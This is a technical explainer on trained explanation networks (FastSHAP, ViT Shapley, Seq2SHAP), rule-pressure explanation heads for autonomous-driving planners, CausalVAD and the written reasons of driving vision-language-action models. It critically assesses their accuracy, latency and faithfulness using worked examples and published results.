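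## Training a small network to predict the explanation

Engineers run a slow explanation method, or parts of one, outside the car on thousands of recorded inputs and train a network, called an explainer, to predict the results. The car can then explain each new input with only one pass through the explainer. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation used for training is spread across all later explanations.

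An explainer can in principle avoid the saturation problem of gradient estimates, because it learns from actual removals. Most trained explainers predict Shapley values.

### Dividing the credit between two objects

Suppose a planner's braking score is 0 on an empty road, 6 with only the lead car present, 4 with only a pedestrian and 7 with both. Removing the car from the full scene lowers the score by 7 − 4 = 3, and removing the pedestrian instead lowers it by 7 − 6 = 1. These effects add up to 4, although the score is 7. Adding each object alone to the empty road raises the score by 6 for the car and 4 for the pedestrian, which add up to 10. The two objects' effects overlap by 3 points, which the removal method leaves out and the addition method counts twice.

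The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on cooperative games by Lloyd Shapley, splits the overlap. Imagine the objects entering the scene in a random order, and credit each with the average change it causes on entering:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here v(S) is the output when only the objects in S are present, and S contains the objects that entered before i. The car adds 6 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 4.5. The pedestrian adds 4 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to 7.

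The right number for the pedestrian, 1 or 2.5, depends on the question. The 1 is how much less the car would have braked without the pedestrian. No single intervention on this scene produces 2.5. However, if either object alone were enough to produce the full score of 7, removing one at a time would give both a score of zero, while the Shapley value would give each 3.5. An explainer could therefore predict Shapley values perfectly and still mislead an investigator who reads them as the effects of removal.

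The choice of v matters as much. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, avoid re-running the model by building v from attention weights multiplied by their positive gradients. In the simplest of their three versions, v adds up one number per token. Each token then contributes the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is that number, and averaging over orders doesn't change it. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that such values describe the model only as well as the attention-based score does.

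Exact calculation requires v for every combination of objects, which means 2ᴺ runs for N objects. At the invented figure of 5 ms per run of the planning head, this takes about five seconds for ten objects and about 180,000 years for fifty.

### FastSHAP

KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation from 2017, samples combinations and fits the shares by regression. It looks for shares that minimise the weighted average of

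(v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ over the objects in S)²,

where ∅ is the empty scene. The weights favour very small and very large combinations, and all the shares together must add up to v(everything) − v(∅). In the two-object example, this means minimising (6 − φ_car)² + (4 − φ_ped)² with φ_car + φ_ped = 7. The solution is 4.5 and 2.5, the Shapley values again, with each term missing by 1.5.

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every input. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one network, the explainer, to output the shares, using the same squared error as its loss. Each training step draws an input and a few random combinations, runs the model on those combinations and adjusts the explainer. Training doesn't require precomputed Shapley values, because the loss compares sums of shares with ordinary model outputs. With enough data and a flexible enough network,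 the loss is lowest when the explainer outputs the exact Shapley values.

The network's raw outputs may not add up to the total, so FastSHAP spreads the difference equally over them. If the total is 7 and the raw shares are 5.2 and 2.6, their sum is 0.8 too high, so FastSHAP subtracts 0.4 from each to get 4.8 and 2.2. In this example, the correction brings the shares, taken together, closer to the true values, and Jethani and colleagues prove that it does so in general.

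Most models cannot process an input with parts missing. FastSHAP's default solution is a surrogate, a second network that receives a partly hidden input and learns to predict what the original model outputs for the whole input. Since many inputs can share the same visible part, the surrogate learns the original model's average output over them.

This default can give credit to a feature that is only correlated with the cause. Suppose a planner's braking score is 6 when a driveway is present and 0 otherwise, regardless of mailboxes. In the data, driveways and mailboxes always appear together, in one frame out of ten. If only the mailbox is visible, the surrogate predicts 6, because every frame with a mailbox also contains a driveway. It also predicts 6 when only the driveway or both are visible, and 0.6 when both are hidden. The driveway and the mailbox therefore each receive a share of 2.7,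 although removing the mailbox from the road would not change the planner's score.

This is a defect for a causal audit, although Jethani and colleagues consider it an advantage because the shares reflect the information each feature carries. FastSHAP also works with other choices of v, including one that fills in fixed values, so engineers can train it on real removals instead.

On four sets of tabular data, methods that compute each explanation from scratch needed at least 200 model runs per input to match one pass through FastSHAP, and the original KernelSHAP needed at least 600. For images, Jethani and colleagues explained a convolutional classifier. They could not compute exact Shapley values, so they removed or added image regions in order of estimated importance and measured the classifier's average accuracy as they did so. The table shows the results for Imagenette, a set of photographs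 in ten classes.

| Method | Accuracy while removing regions (lower is better) | Accuracy while adding regions (higher is better) | Minutes for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,089.5 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586.1 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

FastSHAP took about 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 65 seconds for KernelSHAP. Training it took 146 minutes, about as long as KernelSHAP takes to explain 135 images. But GradCAM, a gradient method that needs no training, did almost as well as FastSHAP when regions were removed, and took 18 milliseconds per image.

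### Hiding patches from a vision transformer

A transformer can leave out part of an image more cleanly than a convolutional network can. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) set the attention scores for hidden patches to a large negative number in every layer. The softmax turns these scores into weights of practically zero, so no other token receives information from the hidden patches. An unmodified classifier's predictions changed little while fewer than a quarter of the patches were hidden, but drifted as more were hidden. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images. This copy is a surrogate like FastSHAP's and can spread credit between correlated objects in the same way.

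The ViT Shapley explainer outputs one share per patch and class. It is larger than the classifier it explains, because it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned classifier and adds an attention block and three further layers. An explanation therefore takes a little more computation than a forward pass of the classifier. Training on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

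On both datasets, removing the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest lowered the predicted probability of the correct class faster than removing those ranked highest by any of the ten other methods. The average probability during removal was 0.691 on Imagenette, compared with 0.779 for the best alternative and 0.951 for random removal. On MURA it was 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the best alternative.

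ViT Shapley took 10.1 milliseconds to explain an Imagenette image, while RISE, which averages over 2,000 random masks, took 8,213 milliseconds. The comparison favors ViT Shapley because it processed images in batches of 16, while RISE processed them one at a time. A driving system has to explain each frame as it arrives, so it may not reach the batched speed.

Covert and colleagues also compared the ViT Shapley explainer with KernelSHAP, run until it converged, on 100 images. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model runs to match the accuracy of one pass of the explainer. However, the explainer's shares correlated at only about 0.8 with the converged ones, which leaves over a third of the variation unexplained. The converged shares also did better in the removal test (0.589), but took between 30 minutes and two hours per image to compute.

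The training loss cannot reveal how large the remaining error is. Covert and colleagues prove that

average error ≤ √(2H × (L − L\*)),

where L is the explainer's loss, L\* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(d − 1), which is about 5.9 for d = 196 patches. L\* is not zero. In the two-object example, the exact shares miss both single-object scores by 1.5, which gives a loss of 2.25. For a real model nobody knows L\*, so the loss is useful for comparing two explainers but doesn't put a number on the error of either.

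### Explainers for language and vision-language models

The slow method needs more computation as models grow. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 thesis, reports that it takes 3.47 seconds per text for BERT, a small language model, on a data-centre graphics card. That is more than 150 times as long as one forward pass. The thesis therefore trains a model to predict every word's Shapley value directly.

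*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) extends this to large vision-language models, which resemble the first part of a driving VLA. Its method is meant to measure how far an answer comes from the text rather than the image, as when a model says a banana is yellow although the image shows that it isn't. Its v measures how much a set of question words and image regions moves the answer towards the one the model gives from the text alone.

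Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' explainer, Seq2SHAP, takes activations from the frozen model's middle layer as input instead of the raw image. Its training also differs from FastSHAP's, because running a large model on new combinations at every training step would take too long. The researchers instead ran the model on a fixed set of combinations once per example, solved the regression for rough Shapley values, and trained Seq2SHAP on those values.

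They then combined the shares into one score per answer, which is high when the text dominates, and checked it against KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples. For this they used Qwen3-VL-8B and two sets of yes-or-no questions about images, VLind-Bench-LP and POPE. They had trained the explainer on questions from VLind-Bench-LP but not on any from POPE.

| Method | Model runs | Seconds per answer | Correlation, POPE | Correlation, VLind-Bench-LP |
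|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 samples | 1,500 | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 200 | 3.30 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

The speed-up is large, and the result on POPE shows that the explainer can handle at least one unfamiliar dataset. But the correlations are for the combined score, which averages over all words and all image regions. Errors on individual regions can cancel out, and the training loss directly rewards getting the combined score right. The table therefore doesn't show whether Seq2SHAP identifies the right region, which someone investigating why a car braked would need to know. The comparison also covered only 64 and 84 examples.

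A coarse question, such as how much a model relies on text versus images, may not need an explainer. If the whole text is one player and the whole image is the other, computing exact Shapley values takes four runs: both, text only, image only and neither. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used these two-player values to fine-tune eight models to rely less on text, and accuracy averaged 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. An engineer could use the same four runs on a driving VLA, with planned speed as the output, to compare the roles of the camera images and the written instruction.

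### Building the explainer into the model

*Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers* (Khanal, Brodie and colleagues, 2022) builds the explainer into the classifier. Its model, CAT-XPLAIN, adds one learned token to a vision transformer. The token passes through all layers with the image patches, and a selection head turns the token's final activation into a probability for each patch. The model then selects a fixed number of patches as its explanation, in the same pass that produces its answer.

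Classifier and selection head train together on

λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × selection loss.

The selection loss falls when blanking the selected patches makes the predicted class less likely. Khanal and colleagues tested CAT-XPLAIN on telling apart two digits, two items of clothing, and birds from trucks, and compared it with a separate explainer for a frozen transformer. They measured how often each model kept its answer when it received only the selected patches. With 5% of the patches, CAT-XPLAIN kept its answer for 93.6% of the digits, against 74.4% with the separate explainer. For birds and trucks, both scored about 70% with 5% of the patches, while with half of the patches CAT-XPLAIN scored 83.2% and the separate explainer 77.8%.

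The trade-off was lower classifier accuracy, which fell from 89.5% to between 82.5% and 84.7% on birds and trucks, depending on the settings. On digits, it fell from 99.3% to between 96.8% and 98.6%.

Joint training also makes the selection loss harder to interpret, because the model can lower it either by choosing better patches or by changing how it classifies, for example by losing confidence whenever the chosen patches are blank. The explanation may well be faithful to the new model, but it does not explain the original, so it cannot help investigate an accident that involved the original. A manufacturer who rebuilt a planner this way would have to repeat its safety tests. Adding an attribution head to a driving planner raises the same issue unless the planner stays frozen.

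### How a trained explainer goes wrong

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The slow reference method credited the words "not amazing", but the trained explainer highlighted "Better than" instead. Nothing in its output indicated a problem. The correction that makes the shares add up to the right total hides such errors, because it works even when the individual shares are wrong.

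Such errors are most likely in unfamiliar scenes. The proofs that these training methods lead to exact Shapley values apply only to the kinds of input that occur in training. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), for instance, proves this only for situations that the agent encounters. If the training recordings contain no overturned lorries, the explainer's output for a scene with one is an extrapolation.

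Beechey and Şimşek adapted FastSHAP to agents that learn by trial and error. They fill in hidden information by averaging over the situations the agent tends to get into. An updated agent gets into different situations, so the correct shares can change even in a scene where it still takes the same action. Their explainer therefore keeps training as the agent changes. If a carmaker kept the old explainer after a software update, the explainer's shares could be wrong without any warning, because the correction would still make them add up to the new planner's total.

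An explainer can also learn what explanations usually look like. If the lead car is the main cause in 95% of braking frames, an explainer that always names the lead car will be right 95% of the time but will miss every case where the planner braked mainly for something else, such as a mailbox. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley are vulnerable to this because their explainers receive only the image, so they can't detect when the planner is in an unusual internal state. Seq2SHAP at least has access to the model's activations. Khanal and colleagues raise the related concern that a separately trained explainer may rely on different image features from the model it explains.

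A simple baseline predicts the explanation for each new frame by averaging the explanations of all training frames with similar outputs. Only the explainer's accuracy above this baseline comes from the individual frame.

### Training on rough targets

Retraining after every update would be easier if the measurements took less time. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that an explainer can learn from very inaccurate Shapley estimates, as long as they are right on average.

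If the true share is 4.5 and the estimates for four nearly identical frames are 2, 7, 3 and 6, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, 4.5. In general, for estimates without bias,

loss on rough targets = loss on exact targets + a constant,

and the constant is the variance of the estimates. Noise slows the training down but doesn't change what the explainer learns. Bias does. If every estimate is 1 too high, the explainer will learn 5.5, however many frames it sees.

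Covert and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with 196 patches and the Imagenette photographs. They trained the explainer on one KernelSHAP estimate per image, each from 512 samples, and measured accuracy against reference values computed with a million samples. The explainer's predictions were about as accurate as KernelSHAP estimates from 10,000 to 40,000 samples. They also compared the two approaches at equal total computation, using 2,440 samples per image for direct estimation and 2,257 for the explainer's targets to allow for the computation spent on training. The explainer had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. An estimator with a known bias produced a poor explainer, as expected from the theory.

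FastSHAP was about as accurate for the same computation, so the main gain is flexibility. Engineers can compute the targets once with any unbiased estimator, store them and train by ordinary regression. Computing targets for 10,000 driving frames, with 512 runs per frame, takes about four days at 69 milliseconds a run, or seven hours if only a 5-millisecond planning head has to run again.

However, noisy targets make the problem of typical explanations worse. The explainer removes noise by pooling frames that look alike. A frame in which the planner reacts to something unusual contributes only one rough estimate, so the explainer can hardly separate a rare cause from noise. Engineers could take more samples for frames where the planner behaved unexpectedly, to make their targets accurate, and weight those frames more heavily in training.

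### Sending doubtful cases to the slow method

Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept that some explanations will be wrong and try to detect them. One method trains 20 explainers from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs disagree. The other trains another network to predict the explainer's error. Engineers choose what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation, then use a separate set of examples to set the corresponding threshold for disagreement or predicted error.

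The tests covered two tabular datasets and two text classifiers. The table shows the mean squared difference from a compute-intensive reference explanation, first for all inputs and then for the half that the detectors rated most reliable.

| Dataset | All inputs | Most reliable half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
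| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On Toxigen, the other half must have averaged about 0.057, eight times as much, so the detectors separated good explanations from bad ones well there, but they hardly helped on News.

For doubtful inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues run a slow sampling method and blend its result with the fast explainer's, using weights fitted in advance. The blend can be more accurate than either method alone. For example, if the two methods have independent errors with variances of 4 and 5, the best blend has an error variance of 2.2. On News and Toxigen, the slow method was on average less accurate than the explainer, so switching to it increased the error, but blending still reduced it.

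None of these tests used images. Both detectors also learn from the same data as the explainer, so low uncertainty is weak evidence that an explanation is correct in a scene unlike the training data. For example, twenty explainers that have all learned to name the lead car will give the same answer in the frame with the mailbox.

The slow method also has to keep up with the frames it is given. The sampling method for text used 12 random orders, which takes 12 × N + 1 runs for N features. For fifty objects and a 5 ms planning head, that is 601 runs, or three seconds. At ten frames a second, one graphics card could explain about 3% of the frames without a backlog, and each explanation would arrive too late to influence the current command. Inside the control loop, the detector can therefore only signal the controller to ignore the predicted explanation.

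A planner with such a fast head may not need a trained explainer in the loop. If a shortlist leaves five objects and all others stay in place, there are 32 combinations of keeping or removing the five, and running the head on all of them takes 160 milliseconds. This gives the exact Shapley values for those five objects in the current frame, from the current version of the planner.

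## An explanation head inside a driving planner

A trained explainer can take its input from the planner it explains, so the path and the explanation come out of the same planning cycle. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, built such an explainer, a small network called a head, and reported its speed and accuracy. For every planned path, the head outputs one number for each of six driving rules. A high number for collision avoidance means a small change to the path would greatly reduce that rule's penalty.

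*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying planner, a small transformer that refines random noise in several steps into an eight-second path with ten points per second. Its input is a list of vehicles, lanes and obstacles rather than camera images, so a detector has to run first. The timings below don't include the detector.

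Before explaining this planner, Ye and colleagues added penalties for the six rules to its training loss, fine-tuned it with small adapters, and then froze it. They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates recorded city traffic and moves the car according to the planner's commands. On the hardest test set, the collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 out of 100, while the progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07. The same adapters trained without the rules reached a collision score of only 88.42, so most of the gain came from the rules. All the results for the head concern this adapted planner.

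### Six rules and their costs

Each rule measures a violation z, which is positive where the path breaks the rule. For the speed limit, z is the planned speed minus the limit. For collisions, it is the required gap minus the actual gap to another road user, and the required gap in metres is

0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8,

where c is the closing speed in m/s. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the car needs a gap of 5.7 metres, so a gap of 4 metres gives z = 1.7.

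The lane rule measures how far the car's body crosses the edge of its route. The kinematics rule limits acceleration, braking and curvature, and the comfort rule limits how abruptly they change. The goal rule penalises a path that covers less distance than the car reasonably could.

A smooth function turns each violation z into a penalty of about (z/σ)² when z is positive and about zero otherwise. The scale σ is 0.5 metres for collisions, so a shortfall of 1.7 metres gives a penalty of 11.6. The rule's cost J averages these penalties over the path, and for collisions it gives extra weight to the worst moments.

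### From a cost to a pressure

The gradient of J with respect to the path measures how the cost would change if each point of the path moved slightly. A path has 80 points with four numbers each, two for position and two for heading. Ye and colleagues take the root mean square of the gradient over all 320 numbers:

gᵢ = √(average of (∂Jᵢ/∂x)² over the path's numbers x).

Gradients of different rules have very different sizes, so they divide by a typical value κ for each rule and take a logarithm:

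Aᵢ = log(1 + gᵢ/κᵢ).

κ is the 75th percentile of that rule's gradients in a sample of training data. A gradient of exactly this size gives a pressure of 0.69, and one ten times as large gives 2.40.

They use the gradient instead of the cost because it more directly reflects how strongly a rule would change the path. But the gradient can be a poor measure of how badly the path breaks the rule. In an invented example, one plan exceeds the speed limit by 2 m/s for all eight seconds. Another stays at the limit for seven seconds and then accelerates to 2 m/s above it. The first plan has about twenty times the cost of the second, but slightly lower speed pressure. This happens because moving a point forward makes the car faster before that point and slower after it, so at a constant speed the two effects cancel everywhere except at the end of the path.

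Collision pressure also has no direction and combines all road users into one number, so a high value doesn't show which vehicle is responsible or whether the car should brake or steer.

### The head

Computing the exact pressures takes a separate gradient calculation for each rule, so Ye and colleagues trained the head to predict them. This is another example of amortisation, with exact gradients as the reference explanation.

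The head combines the planner's final activation for the car itself with geometric features of the finished path, and uses the result to attend to the planner's tokens for vehicles, lanes and the route. Six separate two-layer networks then output the six pressures. Training used 100,000 stored examples and changed only the head. The loss penalises wrong values and wrong rankings between frames, with extra weight on frames with high collision pressure.

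### Does the head take any time?

Ye and colleagues timed everything on an RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card.

| Computation | Mean time ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 251.05 ± 39.04 ms |
| Planner with head | 245.50 ± 30.43 ms |
| Planner with exact pressures | 465.29 ± 66.46 ms |
| Head alone, on stored planner states | 8.18 ± 1.20 ms |
| Exact pressures alone, on stored planner states | 62.51 ± 3.69 ms |

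Ye and colleagues report that the planner takes 1.64% less time with the head than without it. The head adds work and removes none, so the saving has to be noise. The comparison covers only five scenarios, and the percentage has a standard deviation of 6.67 points. If that is the spread between scenarios, the standard error is 6.67/√5, or about 3 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10% to +7%. An overhead of 8.18 ms would be 3.3%, well inside this range. The head therefore probably adds less than about 7%, or 17 ms.

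The stored-state timings also seem to omit some of the time added during planning. Computing exact pressures took 62.5 ms on stored states but added 214 ms to a complete planning step. The head's 8.18 ms may be an underestimate for the same reason, though the end-to-end test limits how large the error can be.

The head would take a larger share of a faster planner's time. Zheng and colleagues report about 40 ms for the original planner on a different card, and the head's 8 ms would be a fifth of that. Ye and colleagues don't report times for the slowest few per cent of cases, and a carmaker would need those before putting the head in the control loop.

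### Agreement with the exact pressures

On three nuPlan test sets, the head's pressures had an average rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 with the exact pressures. Squaring this shows that the head accounts for about 30% of the variation in ranks. The average absolute error was 0.20 to 0.24, about a third of the pressure that corresponds to a typical large gradient (0.69).

The head agreed with the exact calculation on the dominant rule in 70.6 to 71.9% of frames. Some of the errors are harmless, because two rules may have almost equal pressures, but the published figures don't separate these near-ties from serious mistakes. They also don't include a simple baseline, such as the score of a head that always names the most common rule.

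A display for a backup driver could name a rule only when its pressure is well above the next highest. An investigator has little reason to use the head, because computing the exact pressures takes 214 ms per frame, or about half a minute for fifteen seconds of driving.

### Pressure and later risk

Ye and colleagues also tested whether high pressure precedes higher risk. They compared each pressure with the corresponding risk over the next two seconds for collisions and the next eight seconds for the other rules, computing a rank correlation over time within each scenario and averaging across scenarios. As a control, they shuffled the pressures among the frames of each scenario, which keeps the values but scrambles their timing.

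| Pressure and later risk | Exact pressure | Head | Head, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision: contact with another road user | 0.234 | 0.160 | −0.002 |
| Collision: short time to collision | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Lane: close to or over the edge | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.000 |
| Speed: above the limit | 0.303 | 0.297 | −0.001 |
| Kinematics: limits exceeded | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Comfort: limits exceeded | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
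| Goal: too little progress | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.027 |

The correlations are weak but positive, and they almost vanish after shuffling, so the timing of the pressures carries information. Among the 10% of frames with the highest collision pressure, contact in the next two seconds was 1.6 times as common as among all frames (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.0), which is too small a difference for a useful collision warning.

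Another result is much weaker than it looks. When the head's collision pressure ranks frames by the risk of contact, its average precision is 0.514, which Ye and colleagues compare with the 2.37% of frames in which contact followed. But they average the precision over eligible scenarios, which exclude any without contact because average precision is undefined there. In the remaining scenarios, contact follows far more than 2.37% of frames, so random ranking would also score above 2.37%.

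Even a strong correlation would not show that the pressure explains the planner. The car follows its planned path, so a path that breaks the speed limit usually leads to speeding. The value of each rule's cost term might predict later risk just as well, without any gradients, and it would be a stricter control than shuffling. A good planner can also weaken the correlation by replanning in time to avoid the danger that the pressure indicated.

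### Whether the explanation is causal

The exact pressure depends only on the path, the scene and the rules, so the planner's weights and activations affect it only by determining the path. Suppose one planner slows down for a pedestrian and another slows down for a mailbox beside the same pedestrian. If they output the same path, they get the same six pressures, although only the first would stop for the pedestrian on a street without mailboxes.

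The head receives the planner's activations, so its outputs for the two planners could differ. But its training target is the same for both, so any difference counts as an error.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a test for this problem, which is to replace a model's weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. A method for debugging a model should be sensitive to what the model has learned. Rule pressures would probably pass, but only because a planner with random weights outputs a wildly different path. Exact rule pressures would fail a stricter test that compares different planners on frames where their paths agree, because the pressures are identical there by definition.

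Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading ordinary gradient attributions as causal effects. The warning applies even more strongly to a rule pressure, because its gradient stops at the path and doesn't pass through the planner, whereas ordinary attributions use gradients that pass through the model.

The difference matters most when the planner works well. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s and a pedestrian is standing 23 metres ahead. The planner brakes gently and stops the car after 20 metres. The gap always exceeds what the collision rule requires, so the collision pressure is practically zero. But when no recorded human path is available, the goal rule sets a target of about 80 metres in eight seconds, and the car falls about 60 metres short. Goal progress is then the dominant rule, even though it is the only rule that opposes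 stopping, so a passenger who asks why the car stopped would get a misleading answer.

The pressures show which rules the finished plan still fails to satisfy. They can help an engineer find plans that come too close to other vehicles, but they don't explain why the network chose a plan. Ye and colleagues leave validation by intervention to future work. For example, an engineer could remove the vehicle responsible for most of the collision pressure and rerun the planner, which takes 251 ms. An engineer can't remove a rule in the same way, because the planner doesn't compute the rules when it drives. They shaped its weights during training, but no separate part of the network holds them.

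### Rule scores that choose the path

Rules can be real causes of a path if the system uses them to choose that path. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), a frozen planner proposes many paths, and nine small networks score each one, for example on collisions or progress. The final score is the product of four rule terms and a weighted average of five quality terms, and the car drives the path with the highest score.

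An exact intervention therefore takes very little computation. In an invented example, path A has rule terms of 1 and a quality of 0.70, so it scores 0.70. Path B has a quality of 0.95 but a collision term of 0.5, so it scores 0.475 and loses. Setting the collision term to 1 for both paths raises B to 0.95, and B wins. These few multiplications show that the collision term decided the choice. They explain only the selection, and finding out why the planner proposed these paths still requires interventions on the planner itself.

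### CausalVAD

*CausalVAD* builds interventions into the planner to keep it from learning false causes. It starts from VAD, a planner with queries for objects, map elements and the predicted motion of other road users ("agents" in the paper).

The problem is a confounder, a circumstance that affects both what the planner receives and what the human driver does. Suppose that drivers behind a braking vehicle brake 90% of the time at intersections and 50% elsewhere. Intersections make up 30% of all frames, but 80% of the frames with a braking vehicle. In the recordings, drivers then brake in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the frames with a braking vehicle, partly because so many of these frames come from intersections. Backdoor adjustment, a formula from causal statistics, weights each context by how common it is overall:

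P(Y | do(S)) = sum over contexts z of P(Y | S, z) × P(z).

This gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%. The "do" marks an intervention, here making the vehicle brake regardless of where it is.

Driving data has no complete list of contexts, so the method builds a substitute called a prototype dictionary. It runs a trained VAD once over the training data, stores the queries and groups similar ones into clusters. The cluster centres are the prototypes, with 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for agents. The dictionary stays fixed while a new planner trains from scratch.

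Inside the new planner, a small module compares each query S with the prototypes and uses attention to estimate the part C that comes from context. For instance, it compares agent queries with map prototypes, because vehicles on straight lanes nearly always drive straight on and a planner might overlook one that is cutting in. A gate G between 0 and 1 controls how much the module subtracts:

S′ = S − G × C.

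If one number in the query is 3.0, the estimated context is 2.0 and the gate is 0.5, the corrected number is 2.0. A similar module corrects the scores that classify objects and map elements.

Reducing the formula to a subtraction requires assuming that context simply adds something to the features. The paper calls its method an approximation of backdoor adjustment and does not claim to prove that it identifies the causal effect. The prototypes are another weakness. They are ten clusters of object queries, a number chosen to match the ten object categories in the data, so they may mostly represent types of object, and an object's type is often a legitimate reason to brake.

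The modules add little computation. Latency on an RTX 3090 rose from 179 to 185 ms, and the number of parameters rose from 119.3 to 124.0 million. On recorded drives, the average path error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 14.18% to 19.42%.

These improvements don't show that the planner now relies on the right causes. As a more direct test, *CausalVAD* added noise to the queries. With the strongest noise on the map queries, the path error rose to 2.35 metres for the small version of VAD but only to 0.86 metres with the modules. *CausalVAD* presents this as proof that the modules cut spurious links. But the noise disturbs useful information as well as spurious information, and a planner that ignored the map would be unaffected. Adding noise only to information that should not matter,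 such as the type of a distant roadside object, would show whether the modules cut spurious links or only made the planner use the map less.

Like CAT-XPLAIN, CausalVAD is a new model, so it doesn't explain the original even if its modules work as intended. Removing Ye and colleagues' head leaves every path unchanged, whereas CausalVAD's corrected queries feed directly into the plan, and all the planner's weights come from a new training run. Guo and colleagues point out that methods that retrain a planner can't audit one already on the road. *CausalVAD* argues for causal reasoning as a design principle rather than "a post-hoc analysis tool".

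CausalVAD itself needs explaining, and its gates are a convenient place to intervene. Setting the gate for one vehicle's query to zero and re-running the later modules would show how much the correction changed the path. This would test whether the module matters in a given frame, but we would still have to delete the vehicle's query to find out whether the planner was reacting to that vehicle.

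## The reasons a driving model writes for itself

Some driving VLAs write a short reason before they output a path, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". This reason seems to explain the path without any added module, and it comes from the driving model itself, unlike the output of an activation-to-text decoder. To test it, an engineer has to check separately whether the truck influenced the path and whether the sentence did.

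### From the text to the path

In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a vision-language model processes the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a one-sentence reason token by token. At each layer, it stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in a key-value cache, which later tokens use to attend to earlier ones. A second transformer, the action decoder, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path, given as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature that cover 6.4 seconds of driving. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action decoder attends to the full cache of the matching layer in the vision-language model. The path can therefore depend directly on the images as well as on the reason.

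A 20-token reason makes up less than 1% of the tokens in that cache. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache takes 454.3 MB with a reason of that length and that the 64 action tokens add 9.44 MB. At that size per token, the cache holds about 3,080 tokens before the action tokens are added. This share does not measure the reason's influence, because a few tokens can still receive much of the attention.

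*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trains one transformer to write a reason followed by ten action tokens, each standing for half a second of movement. Every action token can attend to the reason, the images and the earlier action tokens.

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a narrower connection between the text and the path. Its language model answers questions about the scene in text, then produces one planning token. A separate network generates the path from that token's vector, so the text can affect the path only by changing this vector. Jeon and colleagues argue that the text in such designs is not a reliable explanation of the path. But the vector might encode the decision stated in the text, and the Alpamayo action decoder might not use a reason that it can attend to directly. Only an intervention can show whether the text affects the path in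 either model.

### What the text costs

The developers of three driving VLAs report latency both with and without text:

| Model | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 29 ms | 99 ms |
| TacitVLA | 127 ms | 269 ms |
| AutoVLA | 1.07 s | 10.5 s |

The Alpamayo-R1 figures come from NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which timed a 40-token reason on a workstation graphics card. Writing it took 70 ms, or 1.75 ms per token, which seems too fast for the large version of the model. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the language model in such planners has over 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 16 GB. The card has to read nearly all of them from memory for every token, which should take about 9 ms at its speed of about 1.8 TB per second. The 99 ms was probably measured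 on one of the paper's smaller versions, which go down to 0.5 billion parameters.

Jeon and colleagues measured the released Alpamayo 1 at 10.12 tokens per second on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Its reasons were 11 to 20 tokens long, so writing one used 1.1 to 2.0 of the roughly 4 seconds that each decision took.

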